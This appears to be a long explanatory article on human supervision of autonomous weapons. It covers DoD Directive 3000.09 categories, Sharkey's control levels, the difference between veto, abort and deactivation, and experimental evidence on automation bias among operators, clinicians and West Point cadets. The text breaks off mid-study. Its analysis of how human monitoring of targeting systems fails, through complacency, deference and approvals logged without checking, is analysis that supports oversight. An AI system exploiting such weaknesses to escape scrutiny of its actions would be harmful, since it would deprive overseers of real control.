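# Human supervision of lethal autonomous weapons, and why an off switch does not by itself prevent harm

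## What does it mean for a person to control an autonomous weapon?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input once someone has activated it. Diplomats usually call such weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. They are older than the current wave of artificial intelligence. From the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars on its own, which arguably makes it an autonomous weapon, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in the American law and security journal Just Security.

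It is harder to say how many weapons fit the definition today. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition (a drone with a warhead that flies over an area until it has a target), which Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous. But in *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that Russia has come closest but that nobody has yet fielded a drone that does the whole job alone. The same paper later describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems", so even specialists use the word loosely. Governments have discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 but still have no agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the United States Congress.

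In response to concerns that autonomous weapons will kill the wrong people, many states promise human supervision. This can mean that a person approves each attack, watches it, or can stop it. These are different jobs, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to follow a single attack from start to finish.

### One attack, step by step

Suppose a missile battery guards an airfield. Its radar picks up an object (detection). Software compares the object's speed, height and path with stored patterns and labels it a hostile missile, a friendly aircraft or an unknown (classification). The object then goes from something to watch to something to shoot at (selection). The United States Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, defines this step as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". Someone with authority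 then agrees to fire (approval), and an interceptor leaves the launcher (release). For a few seconds afterwards, it may still be possible to destroy the interceptor or steer it away (abort), if its makers built in the means.

With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack a target until a person approves the attack. If the operator is unsure, distracted or out of the room, the system does not fire.

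With a human on the loop, the system selects a target and attacks it unless a person supervising it intervenes. The operator can stop the attack only in the time between target selection and weapon release. If the operator is distracted and does nothing, the system fires, whereas a system that required the operator's approval would not.

When a human is out of the loop, no person can approve or stop an individual attack. The system may not allow such control, or it may have lost contact with the people who had it. Someone still chose to switch the weapon on, in that place and against that kind of target. American officials give those earlier choices a lot of weight. The Congressional Research Service explains that in United States policy, human judgment over the use of force means broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why a weapon is used, and does not require manual control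 of the weapon.

### The American categories

Directive 3000.09 defines its own categories of weapons, which come up constantly in the debate. In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but no new text had appeared by early December, so the 2023 definitions are still in use.

A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon designed to let operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

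The Congressional Research Service pairs semi-autonomous weapons with a human "in the loop," operator-supervised weapons with a human "on the loop," and autonomous weapons with a human "out of the loop." These pairings are roughly right, but they fail in several cases, some of which matter a good deal when judging a promise of human control.

Under the directive, supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons. Its definition expressly includes systems that an operator can override. A reader who takes "autonomous" to mean that nobody can intervene will misread American policy and any statement that a given weapon "is not fully autonomous".

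The semi-autonomous category allows more autonomy than the phrase "in the loop" suggests. Such a weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones selected, time the shot and guide itself in, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. The operator can approve a whole group at once, but the group must be specific, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than a particular model of tank. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. The category's wording does not settle whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, since a person approved the group but not the individual tank that a drone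 is about to hit.

Some homing missiles raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The category includes missiles that lock on to a target only after launch, as long as the crew follows procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the selected target when it switches on. A person chose the target, but if another vehicle has driven into the seeker's field of view since then, the earlier approval does not prevent the missile from homing in on that vehicle instead.

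What a weapon can do may also differ from how a military uses it. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", and by some measures they could count as autonomous weapons. Yet the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once an Altius has identified a possible target, the operator must make the final decision. If so, there is a human in the loop even though the drone could operate without one, and a change of orders could put the same drone in another category. Outsiders can find it hard to establish how a weapon was used, as with the Turkish Kargu-2 drone. A 2021 United Nations report described its use against retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. The manufacturer disputes this, saying that a human operator carries out the drone's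 strike missions.

The last mismatch, between "on the loop" and the American definition of a supervised weapon, matters most for supervision. "On the loop" refers only to the person's position, while the American definition requires that the operator be able to end the engagement in time. A trained soldier at a console with a stop button is on the loop. Whether the weapon also meets the American definition depends on how quickly the soldier notices a mistake and how quickly the weapon acts, which cannot be determined from a description of the equipment.

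### Sharkey's five levels

The loop terms also do not distinguish a commander who has studied a target for an hour from an operator who clicks "yes" to a computer's suggestion. Noel Sharkey's *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) sets out a finer scale, adapted from research on how people supervise machinery. Sharkey chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that campaigns for limits on these weapons, and his judgments are those of an advocate.

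| Level | What the program does | What the person does | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not choose the target | Deliberates about the target before starting any attack | The ideal |
| 2 | Provides a list of targets | Chooses which to attack | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | Selects a target | Must approve before the attack | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Selects a target | Has limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
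| 5 | Selects a target and starts the attack | Nothing | Unacceptable |

Levels 1 to 3 put a human in the loop, level 4 puts a human on the loop, and level 5 leaves humans out of the loop. Sharkey draws his line between acceptable and unacceptable control within the human-in-the-loop category, which many governments offer as the safe one, because people who only have to approve a computer's choice tend to assume it is correct and stop looking for evidence against it. He has a similar worry about level 2 when the program ranks its list, because a hurried operator will tend to choose whatever is at the top. Even at level 1, he says the commander should know the situation in the target area at the time of the attack, be able to notice changes since the planning, have time to think, and have a quick way to suspend or abort the attack.

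Sharkey also makes a legal argument against level 4. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, presumes that a person is a civilian when there is doubt, and a weapon that attacks unless somebody objects reverses this presumption. The argument is strongest when the targets are people or occupied vehicles. It is weaker when the target is an incoming missile that will hit unless the weapon responds quickly and automatically, but Sharkey's table does not distinguish the two cases.

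Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) use Sharkey's scale to propose rules under which the level of control that the law requires would depend on what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it will perform its tasks. They also reword level 4. In their version the supervisor "retains the power to override its choices and abort the attack", with no mention of limited time. Sharkey's operator has a few seconds to veto an attack, while theirs can also call the weapon back after it has set out.

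### Veto, abort and deactivation

Talk of an "off switch" or of "the ability to intervene" runs together powers that work at different moments.

A veto is a person's power to refuse or cancel an attack that the machine has proposed or is about to make. A person in the loop can veto by withholding approval, but a person on the loop has to intervene after the machine selects the target and before it fires.

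To abort is to stop an attack after the weapon has been released. This requires a munition that can still receive and obey a command, a working link to it, and enough time before impact. Many weapons allow a veto but not an abort. For example, a crew can decline to launch a fire-and-forget missile but cannot recall it. Other weapons allow an abort only for part of the flight. Just Security describes earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, that could continue pursuing a selected target after losing the data link, when the operator could no longer abort the attack.

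Deactivation means switching off the system or its ability to fire. It prevents attacks that have not yet begun. When the crew of the airfield battery shuts down the launcher, the next interceptor does not launch, but one already in the air may well fly on. The distinction between preventing an attack and stopping one under way is less clear for a loitering munition, because the weapon to be switched off is itself in flight.

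Official documents often don't specify which power over a weapon they mean. Directive 3000.09 refers to overriding a weapon's operation, terminating engagements and deactivating system functions, but doesn't specify whether terminating an engagement includes recalling a munition already in flight. A government could promise that operators can always intervene and technically keep that promise with a switch that disables the launcher, yet have no way to save the people targeted by a missile already launched.

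### Software that recommends targets

A decision-support system is software that classifies or recommends targets but does not release a weapon. The Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon uses for intelligence and targeting, is an example. Directive 3000.09 does not cover autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so decision-support software can fall outside it, even when its output leads to a strike within minutes.

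When decision-support software mistakes a farmer's truck for a rocket launcher, nothing happens until a person acts on the label, so the risk depends on how often people do. If an autonomous weapon makes the same mistake, the attack is already under way, and preventing harm depends on whether anyone notices and can stop it. News coverage often treats the two as one subject and uses evidence about one as proof about the other. But an experiment on analysts who accept bad recommendations is weak evidence about a crew that has seconds to halt a missile.

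Bondar and Mande want to remove part of this boundary. They argue that software which fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike does exactly what the American definition of an autonomous weapon describes, and that the drone that carries out the strike is less important. They have a point about where the target is chosen. However, their proposed definition still covers only agents that select and engage "without further intervention by a human operator", so it excludes software that must wait for a person's approval.

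That wait may not last. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported in June 2026 on a revised, unpublished American targeting doctrine. The doctrine describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", or from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements are compatible because the passage comes from a chapter on the future of targeting and the official was describing the present.

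### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Every arrangement short of full autonomy relies on a person to catch the machine's mistakes, and psychologists have identified ways in which people fail to do so.

Automation complacency means watching an automated system less closely than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Paying little attention to a machine that rarely fails, and does no harm when it does, is sensible and so doesn't count as complacency. Automation bias means relying too much on a machine's output, and it leads to two kinds of error. If the airfield battery's computer labels an airliner a hostile missile and the operator approves the shot, the operator has made an error of commission by acting on wrong output. If the operator does nothing about a real missile because the computer gave no alert, that is an error of omission. On-the-loop supervision blurs this distinction,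 because an operator who watches the battery prepare to fire on the airliner and doesn't intervene has followed the computer's wrong output by doing nothing.

Complacency concerns an operator's attention and automation bias concerns reliance on the system, but research on the two overlaps, and writers do not always distinguish them. For example, Sharkey's account of automation bias includes operators who disregard contradictory information and operators who never search for it, and the second group could equally be called complacent.

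People also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, in which they reject a machine's advice when it is right. For example, an operator may refuse to fire on a real missile after a week of false alarms. A military would like its operators to have calibrated trust, which means relying on a system about as much as its measured accuracy justifies. This is hard for operators who have never seen that accuracy measured under the conditions in which they will fight.

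The political debate is mostly about more general standards. Many states and campaigners want the law to require "meaningful human control", while the United States uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Neither phrase has an agreed definition. The usefulness of whichever standard prevails will depend on whether people can supervise these weapons at all, when the work consists of long quiet stretches and a few seconds in which to act. It will also depend on how easily they defer to a machine's label for what is on the screen, and on what the power to stop a weapon achieves, given everything that has to go right between the command and the moment of impact.

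## Why do people stop checking a machine that is usually right?

Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied why people stop checking machines, first with radar operators, then with pilots and more recently with doctors. They have found that supervisors may stop because they are bored, busy with something else, or out of practice at the job the machine has taken over. An alert and experienced supervisor may also stop because the machine's record gives good grounds to trust it, and rest or discipline will not change that.

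Most of the laboratory work used simulated flying or medical decisions, so its error rates do not carry over to weapons, but the mechanisms that lead people to stop checking may well apply.

### Long watches and rare errors

During the Second World War, British airmen who searched for submarines by radar missed more contacts the longer they sat at their screens. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory and published his results in 1948. For two hours, his volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps and responded whenever it jumped twice the usual distance, which happened only occasionally. After the first half hour, they missed noticeably more jumps. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

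A person on the loop has a similar job. They wait for the machine to make a mistake, and the better the machine is, the longer they wait. The comparison is not exact, because an air-defence crew, unlike Mackworth's volunteers, usually has other things to look at, which causes problems of its own.

### Attention goes to other work

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they also had to notice when the routine missed one. For some participants the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high, while for others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant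 routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose routine varied.

When monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. So the failures were easy enough to see, and people missed them because they were also steering and managing fuel. This doesn't contradict Mackworth, since half an hour is short compared with a night watch, but it means a crew can stop noticing a machine's failures long before fatigue sets in.

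People apparently kept checking the changeable routine because its behaviour varied, and steady behaviour let them stop. That is awkward for weapons designers, because engineers and commanders have good reason to want a system that behaves the same way every time.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed later research and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also concluded that attention plays a central part in automation bias. Operators are sometimes right to shift their attention from a display that the automation handles well to work that nobody else is doing, but they then notice the machine's failures only by chance. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a medical review, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when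 it has been generally reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is nearly over, all of which could be true of a missile crew on an ordinary night.

### The alert takes the place of the search

People sometimes follow a wrong instruction even when the evidence against it is on the same screen, and distraction alone does not explain why. In 1996 the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and in this case the person acts on the alert without reading the gauges.

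*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that separates this effect from ordinary carelessness. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, using a joystick to stay on course while they watched four gauges and a map. Over eight trials of a little more than eight minutes each, they had to press a button in response to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid handled 88 events correctly, gave no alert for six, and displayed a wrong instruction for the other six.

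| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed, out of the 6 for which the aid gave no alert | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students without the aid almost never missed the six events for which the aid gave no alert, so those events can't have been hard to see. The aid's wrong instructions caused even more errors. Almost a quarter of the aided students followed all six, and only one followed none.

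Even so, the aided students did better overall. In the abstract of *Does automation bias decision-making?*, the journal article on the experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) report that people without the aid outperformed those with it. The totals in the NASA report show that this was true for the events on which the aid failed, but not for the task as a whole. The aided students' average of 88.67 was very close to 88, the score someone would get by always following the aid.

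The aid was worth having if the aim is to get as many events right as possible, but the students did badly if their job was to catch its mistakes. They resisted only about a third of the wrong instructions, although the correct information was in front of them.

The students did this even though they thought the aid was fallible. It was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving correct instructions, but on average they estimated each figure at about 82% or a little lower. Students who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task tended to make more errors. The correlation was 0.66 for errors of commission and 0.44 for errors of omission, where 1 would be a perfect match. However, Skitka collected these opinions after the session, so students who had relied on the aid may have been describing what they had just done, and the correlations don't establish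 what caused what.

Adding a second person made no significant difference either. In another experiment in the same report, 144 students worked alone or in pairs with an aid that again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average they made 1.85 errors of omission and 3.25 of commission. Showing the word "Verify" on the screen did not make a significant difference, nor did telling students beforehand that they must check every instruction. When Skitka explained the two kinds of error in advance, students made an average of 2.59 errors of commission, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training, but no fewer errors of omission. This suggests that training can reduce errors of commission, at least among students over a single session, although Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias.

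In experiments with prescribing software, Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi measured the share of time people spent viewing the information they needed to check a prescription. That share was smaller when people had the software's help, and when the software was wrong, less checking was associated with more prescribing errors. So at least part of the problem is that people never look at the contrary evidence, rather than seeing it and discounting it.

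Workload does not fully explain why people stop checking. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, wrong alerts led to errors of commission more than half of the time, and neither interruptions nor more complex cases changed the result. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because it suggests that people simply trust the computer too much and need retraining. Several mechanisms can produce the same mistake, and training doesn't address all of them.

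### When deferring is the reasonable choice

One of those mechanisms involves no lapse. Suppose an air-defence computer classifies radar tracks (the moving objects a radar is following) as hostile or friendly and is right on 99% of them, while the operator, judging alone, is right on 90%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the operator is no more likely to misjudge a track the computer got wrong than any other track.

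Suppose the computer is right on 990 of 1,000 tracks, and the operator wrongly disagrees with it on a tenth of those, or 99. The computer is wrong on the other 10, and the operator correctly disagrees on nine of them. They disagree 108 times in all, and the computer is right in 99 of those cases. An operator who learns this will defer every time. Overriding the computer at every disagreement would raise errors from 10 to 100.

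But an operator who always defers catches none of the nine errors they could have caught. Although each decision to defer is likely to be right, the operator and the computer together make exactly the mistakes the computer would make alone.

This reasoning treats every error as equally bad, which a supervisor should not do. If half of the tracks are hostile, an operator who vetoed every disputed attack would block 11 correct attacks for each wrongful one prevented. Those vetoes would do far more harm than good if the blocked attacks were aimed at missiles heading for a barracks. They might be justified if the wrongful attack would have destroyed an airliner and a second look would cause only a short delay.

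The mix of tracks matters even more. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 are hostile, and the computer and the operator are as accurate as before on both hostile and friendly tracks. The computer now labels about 20 tracks hostile, and about 10 of those are friendly aircraft. The operator disputes roughly 10 of the 20 labels and is right about nine of them. In nearly all the other disagreements, the operator suspects a friendly aircraft that the computer has correctly cleared.

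The computer still leads 99 to 9 overall. An operator who knows only that record will defer even when a veto would save a friendly crew. To do better, the operator would need a separate record for each kind of disagreement. That requires finding out afterwards who was right, which may never be possible in combat.

Assuming that the errors are independent also overstates how useful supervision is, because bad weather or a broken transponder (the device that identifies an aircraft to radar) can mislead both the computer and the operator. Suppose that whatever fools the computer also fools the operator half the time, while the operator's overall accuracy stays at 90%. They now disagree 100 times, and the computer is right in 95 of those cases, so the operator has more reason to defer to it and can catch at most five errors.

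At the extreme, the operator sees only the symbol that the computer has assigned to the track and has no basis for disagreeing with it. The operator then catches none of the ten errors, but the log would still record a person's approval of every attack. Crews of the American Patriot missile system who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 faced a version of this problem.

### Losing the skill to check

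The operator's 90% may not last either. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable at it, then ask the same people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. People lose skills they don't use, so someone who has only monitored a process for months may be little better than a beginner at running it. Yet they have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

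Bainbridge also warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant could give a misleadingly good impression of how well supervision works, because they had learned to do the work by hand and their successors would not have. She was even more pessimistic about checking a computer's decisions. If an organization uses a computer because it can weigh more information faster than a person can, a person cannot follow its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable.

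Her essay contains no experiment, but some measurements now come from medicine. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by about 6% three months after they began using AI support. They caution that research on how AI affects people's own thinking is still young and needs further support. Radar operators may lose skill faster or slower than clinicians.

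Even a modest loss of accuracy would matter, because it would strengthen the case for deferring to the computer. If the air-defence operator's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, and the errors are again independent, the operator and the computer disagree on 206 of 1,000 tracks, and the computer is right on 198 of those. An operator who defers gets less practice, so their accuracy may fall further.

### Why a better machine can be harder to supervise

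Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the research on automation bias and concluded that greater accuracy can make the bias more likely. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, restate the reasoning that people come to trust accurate automation, and those who see a system as highly reliable often fail to evaluate its output critically. A more accurate machine makes fewer errors, but its supervisor catches a smaller share of them, so the total that gets through can rise or fall. Greater accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily cause more harm, though the finding is sometimes read that way.

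Suppose three versions of the air-defence computer each sort 1,000 tracks. The first is right 90% of the time. Its crew expects mistakes and catches 80 of the 100, so 20 get through. The second is right 97% of the time, but its crew has relaxed and catches only six of the 30 mistakes, so 24 get through. The third is right 99% of the time, and its crew catches none of the 10 mistakes. The first upgrade therefore lets more mistakes through, although the second reduces the number to below its original level. These catch rates are invented, and a real crew's could fall more slowly. But a buyer who knows only the machine's accuracy can't work out how many mistakes will get past the crew.

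The few errors left in a very accurate machine also tend to come at bad moments. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how a usually reliable system can make a confident, wrong prediction when a case is unlike its training data, and how a busy clinician may not question it. In war, an enemy has strong reason to create such cases. Accuracy of 99% in exercises may therefore be a poor guide to how the machine will perform in the next hour of fighting, and the crew will have had almost no practice at spotting failures.

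The evidence for the paradox has gaps. Lyell and Coiera found that few studies tested whether people with automation made significantly more errors than a comparison group without it. In the 1993 flight experiment, constant reliability dulled people's attention, even when that reliability was poor. Trust also doesn't rise steadily with accuracy. Romeo and Conti note that a failure, particularly the first, can sharply reduce trust, which may lead to algorithm aversion in a crew.

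Lyell and Coiera's other main finding, which may matter more for weapons, was that automation bias also occurred in people with a single task, typically a diagnosis, when it was hard to verify whether the machine was right. Earlier researchers had tied the bias to doing several things at once. An officer whose only task is approving targets would be in a similar position if checking a target meant comparing several sensor feeds in half a minute. Freeing an officer from other duties would help with the divided attention that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied, but it would not make the check easier.

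### Newer AI tools

So far, people seem to make the same errors with modern AI as they did with the simple alerts in the flight experiments, even though modern AI is better and people have heard so much about its mistakes.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, singles out an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had actually written the suggestions themselves, making the first 10 correct to build confidence and 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists. Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced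 radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Users might soon lose confidence in a real product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, so the results are better evidence of how people respond to suggestions they trust than of error rates in hospitals.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which physicians using a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, showed the same bias. Bengio and colleagues describe a larger experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they already had a favourable view of AI. How much effort a correction takes depends on the design of the interface. An interface that lets operators accept a target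 with one click but requires a written reason to reject it could push them towards approval, however well they understand the risks.

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies published between 2015 and 2025, with 19,774 participants in all. They confirm some older findings and identify other factors, including the user's knowledge of AI and the complexity of the system's explanations. Explanations often make people more willing to accept a system without making their decisions more accurate. Both very technical and very simple explanations can strengthen misplaced trust.

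Unlike a flashing gauge, a language model can present a wrong answer in fluent prose that sounds more certain than the evidence allows. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that this makes people defer more, but none of the studies it identified had tested the idea directly.

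## How often do people accept a wrong target identification?

Published rates range from about 4% to about two-thirds. Some of that spread reflects real differences between tasks and people. The rest arises because studies use different denominators, which may be all trials with advice, only those with wrong advice, or only those in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer.

The experiments all test decision support. A program, a robot or a human adviser offers an answer, and nothing happens until the participant decides.

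Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, wrote about automation bias in time-critical decisions in a 2004 conference paper. One of her examples was the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. When an urgent target appears, an operator has to choose quickly which missile to divert, and software can narrow the options or recommend one. Cummings argued for keeping the operator actively involved, because no aid is perfectly reliable when circumstances change fast. In her example somebody has already identified the target, but later researchers tested identification itself.

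### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*) ran an experiment in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, each person classified ten more aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features hidden.

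In most rounds, an adviser then offered an identification, and the participant could keep or change their first answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether its answer was right or wrong.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little background in AI were the most likely to change their answers after advice from the AI. They measured background with quiz questions and questions about familiarity and experience. In their statistical model, people with the least background changed their answers 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a little more and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that beginners know enough to feel confident about AI but too little to see its limits.

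The curve counts every change of answer after AI advice, whether the change corrected a mistake or abandoned a correct answer. So 25% is not a rate of automation bias, and the drop to 16% could reflect good judgement or stubbornness. A further analysis gives some support to good judgement. Among people with low practice scores, the share of changes that were improvements rose from about half to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. But the curve is least certain at the top of the scale, because only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both quiz questions correctly.

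Most participants were also bad at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%. People who do little better than chance have little reason to prefer their own answer to someone else's. Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

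Across all advisers, participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the first answer about half the time. If people rarely changed an answer that the adviser agreed with, they changed their answers in nearly half of the rounds where the adviser disagreed.

### West Point cadets and civilians

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

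Participants made an error of commission when they dropped their first answer in favour of a wrong one from the AI. The count covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets made this error in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%) and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%), a difference that would very rarely arise by chance.

Later, the same paper reports rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. These rates and the earlier ones are based on different sets of trials. The size of the earlier set suggests that it included every easier round with AI advice, even the half or so in which the advice was right and nobody could make this error. The later rates come from a statistical model of 870 trials, from both groups together, in which the AI was always wrong.

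The model also adjusts for age, sex, practice score, AI background and trust in AI, but the adjustment seems to make little difference. If the AI was wrong in half of the cadets' 516 trials, their 20 errors are about 8% of those trials. The same calculation gives 18% for the civilians.

The second pair is more useful for judging supervision because it shows how often people follow wrong advice when they get it, but it understates the risk for people who start out right. In some of those trials, the participant's first answer was already wrong and the AI agreed with it, so there was no correct answer to abandon. One can estimate the rate without those trials by assuming that people's first answers were right as often as in practice.

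| Errors of commission as a share of | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All the easier trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Easier trials with wrong AI advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Easier trials in which wrong AI advice contradicted a right answer (rough estimate) | 10% | 35% |

Kahn and colleagues do not report the bottom row, which is calculated from the published counts. The civilians' figure would be lower if they had improved since the practice rounds.

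Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups showed algorithm aversion: cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. They conclude that people were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. The counts don't support this well. Cadets "rejected" correct advice 229 times, but the AI could have been right in only about 258 of their 516 trials. Cadets who were right 77% of the time in practice are unlikely to have turned down good advice nearly every time they got it. The count seems to include people who started with the right answer, received matching advice from the AI, and kept their answer.

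Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of the difficulty, noting that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. Readers can therefore use the experiment to compare how often cadets and civilians followed wrong advice, but it does not give a reliable rate of algorithm aversion for either group.

### Were the cadets better judges of the AI?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI gave the cadets better calibrated trust, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were warier of AI than the civilians were. They were more likely to disagree than agree that AI is more accurate than humans, by about 7 percentage points, while civilians were more likely to agree, by about 27 points.

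A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognizing aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians, who were close to guessing. A cadet who could see that the tail was the wrong shape had grounds to reject the AI's answer. Civilians who couldn't tell the aircraft apart might sensibly have deferred to the AI, which the researchers described as extensively tested.

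The gap between the groups remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, which counts in favour of Kahn and colleagues. But a score out of five is a crude measure of skill, and adjusting for it can't fully remove a difference this large. The practice score had no significant effect of its own in the model, whereas in the much larger 2022 survey it clearly predicted how often people changed their answers.

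AI background did not predict errors among the cadets and civilians either. This somewhat weakens the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets, but the model tested for a steady rise or fall in errors as AI background increased, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the 2022 survey.

The groups differed in other ways too. The civilians came from nine countries and the cadets from one academy. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the civilians. Fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets three years later, when many more people had used chatbots and seen them make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognizing an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and that most people's understanding of AI has probably changed little.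 The first point is sound, but the experiment also measures how willing people are to believe an AI, and experience with chatbots could have raised or lowered that willingness.

The best evidence of calibration is that cadets responded to how the adviser was described. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when it had supposedly undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when it was supposedly still in testing. A military would want its officers to pay attention to whether a system has passed its tests. The description made practically no difference to civilians, who changed their answers in 11.7% and 11.4% of trials, respectively. Elsewhere the paper gives higher overall switching rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, so these comparisons are more informative than the rates themselves.

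In this experiment, however, Kahn and colleagues set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the adviser described as "tested" was wrong as often as the other. The cadets could not have known this and reacted sensibly to what they had read. An officer who relies on a test certificate is in the same position when an enemy has changed tactics since the test.

The cadets' answers had no consequences, and they earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course grade for completing the survey, whatever their score. The design also excluded errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the AI gave no advice. These errors could not occur because participants who received no advice still gave one answer before moving on.

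### Deciding whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tried to make the decision feel more serious. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, they ran two simulations of drone warfare, one with 135 undergraduates and one with 423 adults online. They showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike, and explained that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths.

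In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs one after another, each for about two-thirds of a second and each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. The participant said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible. It did not analyse the pictures, and it disagreed with the participant in half of the trials, whether or not the participant was right.

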